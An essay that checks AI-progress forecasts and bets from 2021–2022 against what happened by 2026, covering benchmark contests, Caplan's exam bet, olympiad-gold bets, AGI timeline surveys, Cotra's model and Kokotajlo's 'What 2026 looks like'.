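The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. In January 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not master his exams within six years. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam only once. Barnett, who paid his own $500 at the start,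 wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. He can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, if he thinks an exam is flawed or the grading is unfair.

Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, an A and what would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. An even mix would give an AI only an 11% chance of five As in six exams. He now put his chance of winning the bet at 10–15%, which almost exactly reversed those odds, but he didn't concede.

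GPT-4 might have seen the answers in training, because Caplan had published them on his blog. He was told that the training data was too old to include them, and a new exam gave better evidence. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan graded GPT-4 on an autumn 2023 midterm from a different course, and it scored 74 out of 90.

The bet is still open because it covers Caplan's six most recent exams at the time of the test, but he is very likely to lose. It depends on grades, which are a fairly loose measure of competence in economics. An A on the first exam started at 60 points, and GPT-4 earned one despite scoring 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics. Caplan said its answer to that question failed to apply "basic supply-and-demand".

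## Forecasts of test scores and olympiad mathematics

Caplan and Alexander each bet against one other person. In the same years, larger groups gave probabilities for how well AI would do on standard tests, with AI specialists and skilled generalists answering many of the same questions. Most of their forecasts for mathematics and exam questions were too low.

### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's research group created MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the best model solved about 7% of the problems when the benchmark appeared in 2021, and the computer-science students who tried them solved between 40% and 90%. In August 2021, Steinhardt recruited the forecasters for his contest through Hypermind, which pays people for accurate forecasts.

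| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best score on that date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version (classifying pictures altered to fool the network) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave a 90% confidence range for each result. In July 2022, Steinhardt found that the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside these ranges. The MATH score had almost reached the 52% forecast for June 2025, which he had already thought was surprisingly high. Only the adversarial test result fell short of its forecast. This worried him because it suggested that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its safety.

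The forecasters had little reason to work hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, whose members had no such limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score for 2026 would be higher than the score Google's Minerva model reached in June 2022.

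Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons, and graded them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, a little below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score, GPT-4's 86.4%, was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again guessed far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%.

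Two good forecasts could be luck, but Steinhardt had published his reasons, so he could check those too. He had identified most of the sources of improvement, including larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, but forgot that larger models usually train on more data. He also hadn't considered that the next record might come from a model with less specialised training than Minerva, as it did.

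The MATH forecasts covered only systems that worked without a calculator. In August 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could write and run programs, so this result didn't count toward the forecasts. One defender of the rule pointed out that a program can often try a thousand possible answers and pick the one that works. The 84.3% score is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what a whole product can do.

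### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that 80 of them were superforecasters and 89 were experts in various fields. Participants worked in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

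By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
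| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts did better on all four, although they too thought each outcome was less likely than not. The ratios in the last column measure how strongly each outcome favours the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65. Someone who started out undecided about which group understood AI better would then favour the experts by 65 to 1.

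A ratio of 65 to 1 is far too strong, because the outcomes were not independent. Better language models raised the scores on all four tests, so a forecaster who underestimated language models would get all four wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, AI could win olympiad gold only if the other three scores were also high. The chance of all four outcomes would then equal the chance of gold, and the evidence would favour the experts by only 3.7 to 1. Nobody asked the forecasters how closely the outcomes were linked, so the right ratio is unknown, but it is probably much nearer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

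Results on the other questions suggest the opposite. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. For comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

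The experts' advantage on the AI questions may come partly from a general optimism about their own subjects. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger.

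There were also few AI specialists. Hadshar reports that only five answered the tournament's question about AGI by 2030, and nine answered another about advanced AI. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two unusual forecasts could have changed the experts' figures a lot.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen, and simple formulas do well on both. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. These medians may have beaten the assumption of no change, but not the formula that continued the trend.

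### A bet against rapid progress

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong estimated a greater than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this estimate was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by 1 January 2026.

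| Milestone | Strictly met by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|
| More than 90% on MATH without a calculator | Yes, apparently by the end of 2024 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 |
| More than 80% in every MMLU subject | Unclear, because a high average can hide weak subjects |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or one on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Unclear on cost; the largest runs were probably more than a thousand times too small for the other test |
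| More than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each | Unclear |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Very unlikely, given how often robots still failed in 2026 |
| Tesla cars that make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Unclear; it would take detailed figures from Tesla |

They would lose the bet if two milestones were met. For MATH, the evidence is a Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, in which Barnett (2021) asked for the best score by the start of 2025. The answer was 94.8%. The bet excluded models that had seen the test problems in training, and the problems had been public since 2021, so a strict judge might have wanted to check for this before counting the score. If the score counts, the claim failed in July 2025.

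Only two people took the bet. One bet $500 at even odds on the 2026 deadline. The other risked $1,500 to win $500 on a version that ran to 2030. Some readers objected that the offer did not test the claim it was meant to challenge, because someone who sees a 30% chance of disaster within seven years has no reason to accept even odds on a deadline less than four years away. They added that such a person may also place little value on money that arrives just before the disaster. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so people who expected AGI soon should have been confident that the milestones would be met.

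Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, both long before they had strictly lost. When Barnett conceded, the MATH record was still below 70% and no AI had come close to olympiad gold. He thought he was very likely to lose and wanted to settle the matter.

His confidence had begun to fall in the summer of 2022, when Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH. He then downloaded the problems and read them for the first time. Before making the bet, he had relied on a few examples in blog posts and on statements by other people, including the benchmark's creators, that the problems were hard. Many needed only a standard formula, and he later estimated that about 80% did. He also realised that the earlier record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even in 2021. He concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

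This admission was useful, since anyone who forecasts a test score should look at the test first, but it doesn't fully explain the mistake. Steinhardt's group had built the benchmark, so he knew the problems well, and he still expected slower progress than Hypermind's forecasters did. One of Barnett's readers offered to bet again at the same odds on a harder test than MATH. Barnett declined, saying he didn't know of a good replacement.

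Barnett later reviewed the seven milestones and criticised his reasoning on nearly all of them. He had not noticed that the usual growth in computing power would produce a billion-dollar training run within a few years, or that programs could pass the tests in APPS without being correct. He still thought he had judged the dishwasher milestone well, but none of the others.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

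Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought sudden jumps were more likely. They looked for concrete questions on which their forecasts clearly differed and settled on only one, about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The system had to exist before the contest so that it could not have learned the answers.

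The olympiad has six problems, worth seven points each. In 2024, DeepMind's system reached silver-medal level. This didn't favor either man's forecast, because Christiano had already said that he would not be surprised by a bronze or silver. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points in July 2025, which was enough for gold.

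The exact terms mattered in the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Early in 2025, traders argued over whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano replied that only the 2025 contest still counted, because the AI had to be built before the contest. The market was to pay out only when he or Yudkowsky acknowledged the result, and it did so that December, after Christiano confirmed it.

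Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit each of them should get. The measure is the logarithm, in base 2, of the ratio between the probabilities that they gave to what happened:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Yudkowsky therefore gained one bit over Christiano. If nothing else were known about the two men, this would justify someone who had trusted them equally in now trusting Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano warned against going that far, because neither of them had thought about the question for long. He called it mainly a test of his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. One reader, who had put the chance of gold at 30% and said that this was just an intuition, beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits on the same measure.

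Another reader, an olympiad silver medallist, argued that Christiano was overestimating how hard gold would be. Computers could already solve most geometry problems by algebra, and in a favourable year, such as 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points with no general talent for mathematics. He was right that gold was nearer than Christiano thought. But the 2025 systems reasoned in ordinary language and didn't need such specialised tricks, so their result was better evidence of general ability than success by his route would have been.

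The remaining gap closed within a year. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced perfect scores on that year's problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026). The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and they had to submit their answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human help and that the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. An American investor gave the same problems to four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported a perfect 42 points for each.

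### Why most of the misses were in the same direction

Part of the explanation is that scores had more room to exceed the forecast than to fall short of it. Hypermind's forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, so the result could be at most 12.7 points lower but about 87 points higher. A record also can't go down, and only one team has to succeed to raise it. A good forecaster would therefore have left room for a much higher score. Large jumps had happened before, as on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

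The forecasters also had a misleading trend to work from. The creators of MATH had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and Planned Obsolescence quotes their conclusion that substantial progress would need "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". This was largely correct. Minerva was a large model, but it also had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its solutions step by step, and chose its answers by a vote over many attempts. The mistake was to assume that such improvements would take many years. Trend extrapolation did well across the tournament, but extrapolating from model size would have given poor forecasts for MATH.

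Many forecasters also missed recent news. Steinhardt found that the tournament's superforecasters at first gave only about a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because they didn't know that Minerva had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before its release, so participants were forecasting scores that an unreleased model might already be able to reach. One participant declined to forecast MMLU because he already knew GPT-4's score.

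Forecasters also underestimated spending on training runs. Both groups in the tournament predicted that the most expensive run in 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their assumptions with those of Epoch AI, which put current spending at $60 million and annual growth at 34–91%. The superforecasters expected 6–11%. Spending doubles in almost seven years at 11% growth and in about 13 months at 91%. Even at Epoch's lowest rate, spending would pass $180 million within four years.

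Discussion between the groups did not reliably improve the forecasts. A reader of the tournament's full report pointed out that the experts had started with much higher estimates of training costs and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. That question won't be settled until 2030, but judging by Epoch's figures, the experts moved in the wrong direction.

Some forecasts were too high. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected faster progress in robotics and games than occurred, although they underestimated progress in language. On QuALITY, the tournament's participants underestimated the score, but the Metaculus crowd overestimated the score on the test's hardest part, forecasting 80.6 when the result was 69.7 (elifland, 2022, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score*). The low forecasts of 2021 and 2022 are therefore evidence that forecasters misjudged language models and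 mathematics, but not that technology always moves faster than people expect.

By 2025 the mistake had mostly disappeared. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The improvement since 2022 may partly reflect who took part, because these were different forecasters and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But that half was no more accurate than those who expected it later.

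### What the scores do not show about useful work

In October 2025, three months after AI systems reached olympiad gold, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Few people who can win an olympiad medal would find most office work that hard. An olympiad problem fits in a few lines, includes everything the contestant needs, and has a solution the organisers already know, whereas clients' requests are rarely so complete.

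Even tests that imitate real jobs leave out much of the work. RE-Bench, for example, tests machine-learning research, and the 2025 forecasters predicted its result almost exactly. Epoch AI points out that the tasks are unusually tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A system could therefore match human experts on RE-Bench and still be unable to do their work.

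Test scores are more informative about work that resembles the test. AI systems did well on olympiad problems in 2025, and in 2026 AI systems produced new mathematics, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Research mathematics is much harder than the olympiad, but in both cases someone can check whether a proof is right. But even within mathematics, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, warned that AI systems were already strong enough that some results could create excitement without revealing anything new.

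When Barnett offered his bet, he also thought there was a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He noted that AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012, and that researchers usually then invented harder ones. He lost because he had chosen tests that AI could pass without reshaping the economy, so his broader view could still be right.

The 2025 forecasters predicted test scores fairly well but underestimated how much customers would pay for the models. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that even with the right one, the growth rates many forecasters used would have given at most about $19 billion.

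## Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive

In mid-2022, Elon Musk expected AGI by 2029, the researcher Ajeya Cotra put a 50% chance on a similar event by 2040, and a survey of AI researchers produced an estimate of 2059. All three forecasts are still open, but some forecasters also predicted what would happen along the way, and much of that can now be checked.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 738 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 17% of those contacted. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The machines had to be feasible, but not necessarily in use.

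Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2059. That year isn't the middle respondent's answer, although people often call it the median forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2060 for the same survey.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, with 2,778 respondents. The forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027.

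The wording of the question affected the dates as much as a year of news did. In 2023, the half of respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away. The half who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every occupation only by 2116, almost 70 years after HLMI, although a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job. They expected machines to replace surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI too, which is hard to make sense of.

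Forecasts also depend on who is asked. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its 2025 survey, who had chosen to take a survey about AI forecasting, gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of both problems and adds that no expert can have a track record of predicting AGI.

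### How Cotra's model works

Cotra wrote her 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. She wanted to date "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that she used the date when someone could afford to train such a model as a proxy for its arrival, which might come sooner or later. The calculation goes roughly like this:

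1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does, and assume a neural network of similar size.
2. Use a scaling law to estimate how many training examples that network needs.
3. Estimate the horizon, which is how long the network must work on an example before it finds out how well it did.
4. Multiply these together to get the number of operations in the training run.
5. Project how quickly chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets grow, and find the year when a developer can pay for the run.

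If the horizon is an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as many operations. If the cost of a given training run halved every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the longer horizon alone would delay the forecast date for human-level AI by almost 12 years.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), with chances of roughly 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

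Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar from a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research, to one that could automate most of AI research. She thought AI could then speed up its own development and would soon gain the other abilities. She also thought a model could learn AI research with a short horizon. Part of the ten-year shift therefore depends on the other abilities following quickly. If they don't, her 2040 date describes a smaller event than her 2050 date did.

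Two developments pushed Cotra toward a later date. Companies had been slower to find valuable uses for language models than she expected, and DeepMind's Chinchilla result implied that a network a thousand times larger needs a thousand times as much data, not the roughly 250 times her report had assumed. Some readers objected that discovering a better way to train models can't make AI arrive later. In Cotra's forecast it can, because she fixed the size of the network in advance by comparison with the brain. If a smaller network with more data would do just as well, the same discovery should bring the date closer.

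Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Ajeya Cotra's whole forecasting method and expected human-level AI sooner than she did. Scott Alexander argued in a 2026 retrospective, quoted in Scene Wiki's *Ajeya Cotra*, that most of her assumptions had held up better than her critics', but that an arrival date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

### Metaculus, the tournament and Musk

Metaculus has two questions about AGI, each with its own list of tests. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in school mathematics and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The harder one's tests include a two-hour Turing test and the assembly of a detailed model car, which requires a skilful robot.

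In the spring of 2022, as PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato appeared, the median Metaculus date for the easier list moved more than a decade earlier, to the late 2020s. By the time a trader opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, it had moved earlier still, to 18 October 2025. That date passed, and by July 2026 the median had moved later, to 3 September 2027. The median for the harder list was then 8 November 2030, nearly two years earlier than the September 2032 date that Longterm Wiki had recorded in March.

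Neither question had resolved by July 2026. One Manifold trader bet against the easier list because it includes the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and requires a unified system. Language models can probably meet the other conditions, but developers have little commercial reason to train one on the game.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 2022 tournament's question on AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If Bostrom does so, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 1.09 to 1, which would be weak evidence against the experts' forecast.

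Musk gave no definition with his forecast, and he did not accept Marcus's wager, which would have required one. In March 2024 he went further and wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, again without offering a test. His record with dates is poor. In 2019 he promised a million robotaxis on the road by 2020, and in January 2023 the roboticist Rodney Brooks put the actual number at "solidly zero".

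### What a revision can show

Most of these dates have moved closer since 2022, but that alone doesn't make the old forecasts failures. The 2022 survey allowed for HLMI arriving in 2035, since it gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. Revisions are still evidence about the earlier forecasts, because the people making them know more than they did. Forecasters who expect to move a date next year should move it now, so if someone's dates keep moving in the same direction, they were probably neglecting something.

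The new date can also be wrong. It would have been too hasty to dismiss the older, later forecasts because Metaculus had moved to October 2025. Forecasts can also move later, as a safety researcher's did in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) because of that year's evidence.

### The survey's shorter-range forecasts

AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

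| Task | When the 2023 survey gave it an even chance | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | By 2028 | Probably met early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | Within ten years | Probably met early, given the perfect olympiad scores |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | More than ten years away | Apparently met in 2026, with the Navier–Stokes problem |
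| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | Within ten years | Open |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | More than ten years away | Open |

Like the forecasters of test scores, the researchers expected progress in mathematics to take much longer than it did. The survey as a whole can't be judged yet, because most of its dates are still in the future, and about half of the dates given even odds should turn out too early anyway. Respondents in the later surveys were less optimistic than those in 2016, expecting 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had already asked about to take longer. Even deciding when AI first did something is "hard and subjective", according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded the group's list of milestones.

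### "What 2026 Looks Like", year by year

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could think of, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story.

| Year | Close to what happened | Wrong or doubtful |
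|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Google, OpenAI, Facebook and DeepMind all have GPT-3-sized models trained on images and video |
| 2023 | Hype becomes extreme; revenue covers the cost of training within about a year | Self-driving cars don't seem to be coming soon |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations; the United States and China fight over chips | Interest in chatbots fades; the chip shortage eases; models that write notes to themselves lose the thread; AI propaganda spreads widely |
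| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering; researchers tempt models to misbehave and get confusing results | AI first matches experts at the board game Diplomacy; an AI writes most of a popular LessWrong post |
| 2026 | AI assistants do useful paid work; money pours into AI and chips are scarce | Assistants learn their skills from video games; the internet splits into territories, each with its own AI censorship and propaganda |

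Some of the errors were in timing. In 2022, the United States restricted chip exports to China, and the AI system Cicero played Diplomacy well, though its human opponents didn't know they were playing an AI. In one of the 2024 errors, Kokotajlo was too pessimistic about AI. He thought that letting a model reason in text would disappoint, but OpenAI's o1 used this method very successfully in September 2024.

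Kokotajlo's best prediction was about 2025. In 2021 most people who expected progress thought it would come from larger models, but he wrote that size would no longer be the exciting part and that developers would make models work for longer, in "bureaucracies" of several models that call on one another. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be at each stage and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

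His worst predictions were about politics and society. He expected governments, parties and companies to use AI for large-scale persuasion, and expected this to drive people into separate online worlds. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but that nobody outside the companies and bot farms has good data on how much of this happens. He also overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories.

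*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell from seven of nine predictions for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on the previous year's. The grader spent about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition.

The scenario partly held, which is impressive for such a detailed five-year story. But Kokotajlo attached no probabilities, so nobody can check whether he was overconfident or underconfident. People also remember this scenario because it did well, and have probably forgotten worse ones.

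### The case for slow progress

Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 to counter what he saw as hype about AI, self-driving cars and space travel. He promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. In most of the predictions, he said that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, or not in his lifetime, which he took to end in 2049. Such a prediction is correct if the event has not happened when that year arrives, so Brooks can be proved right much sooner than Marcus, who often gave no date.

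In his January 2023 review, Brooks (2023) marked 14 predictions as accurate and one as too pessimistic. He had predicted that the first restricted driverless taxi service in a large American city would come no earlier than 2021. In 2022 he used such a service in San Francisco. It ran about 32 cars late at night, took twice as long as a human driver and lost $5 million a day. He concluded that progress would be even slower than he had thought in 2018.

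That was a mistake, at least for driverless taxis. Brooks had predicted that before 2032 no such service would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. Waymo opened one to the public in San Francisco in 2024. The prediction failed as worded, unless occasional help from remote staff means the cars aren't driverless. Readers who discussed his *2026 Predictions Scorecard* complained of "lawyering" in how he graded himself.

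His general warning has held up better. Brooks argues that when a person does something well, we can safely guess what else they can do, but that when we guess the same way about machines, we are often wrong. In 2025, for example, AI won olympiad gold but did poorly on freelance projects. Enthusiasts have also predicted progress too early. *2025 in AI predictions* found that forecasts for 2025 made in the previous two years mostly overestimated AI, although people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be optimists.

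So far, economic measures also support slower forecasts. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of about $30 billion, about a thousandth of the American economy. Even in Kokotajlo's scenario, world economic growth had not accelerated by 2026. Astral Codex Ten quotes a sceptic who offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI will not meaningfully disrupt the economy by February 2029.

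A lag of this kind is weak evidence against the survey's forecasts, because HLMI requires only that machines be able to do the work. It is much stronger evidence against Cotra's forecasts, because AI counts as transformative under her definition only if it changes the economy.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by 31 December, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed these forecasts on 13 August.

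| Area | Task with an 80% chance | In August | Task with a 20% chance | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Play *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not met |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not met |
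| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal or conference would publish | Disputed |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should reach about four of the easier milestones and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. By mid-August it had reached two or three of the easier ones and possibly one of the harder ones. In her review, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. People disagree about whether AI could write a mathematics paper unaided. It had settled more than a dozen open questions in the field, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough.

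Ten tasks are a small sample, and Cotra noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. She used two AI models to help with the scoring. The wedding is the most telling failure, since people would pay for that service. Cotra thinks agents still lack the reliability and judgment for a real project of that size.

One of her numerical forecasts had become obsolete by March. The research organisation METR measures the length of programming task that a model completes about half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. The record was 4 hours 49 minutes when she wrote, and her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In her forecasts for 2025, she had instead overestimated nearly all the test scores and expected the three companies' revenue to reach only $17 billion.

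She also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that an AI would outperform the world's best expert in every field. If neither happens, that will be weak evidence about her judgment, because she considered both unlikely.

### How both sides can claim to be right

Two people can agree on everything that AI could do in 2026 and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

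| Source | What has to happen | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Not defined | By 2029 |
| Metaculus, easier list | One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | 2027 (median) |
| Metaculus, harder list | The tests include assembling a model car | 2030 (median) |
| Cotra | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 2040 (median, from 2022) |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (even chance) |
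| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply | 2116 (even chance) |

Whether AGI has already arrived depends on the definition. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester announced that GPT-6 Astra met the definition of AGI it had published 13 months earlier. The same model failed all eleven attempts to put a plug into a socket, so it is nowhere near AGI if the term means being able to do every task. That failure doesn't refute Forrester's claim, because the firm never set such a test. Forrester's announcement also doesn't show that Musk's forecast was right, because Musk never gave that definition.

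Fixed tests like those on Metaculus prevent this kind of switching, but people may not accept the result. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raised the concern that a rigid system with no real ability to learn new things could pass the harder list. Traders in that very small market gave a 76% chance that the system that eventually passes won't seem general enough to be called AGI.

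## Which kinds of claim deserve weight in safety planning

A safety planner has to act on some forecasts before anyone knows whether they are right. One way to choose which forecasts to act on is to sort past claims by kind and check how accurate each kind was. The table does this for the main claims of 2021 and 2022. It leaves out warnings that something might happen, because no outcome could refute them, and forecasts about a larger Gato, because nobody built one. It also leaves out Kokotajlo's scenario, which mixes several kinds of claim.

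| Kind of claim | Number | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A measured trend will or won't continue | 4 | 2 held, 1 partly held, 1 failed |
| A certain method will or won't be enough | 9 | 1 held, 3 partly held, 1 failed, 4 open |
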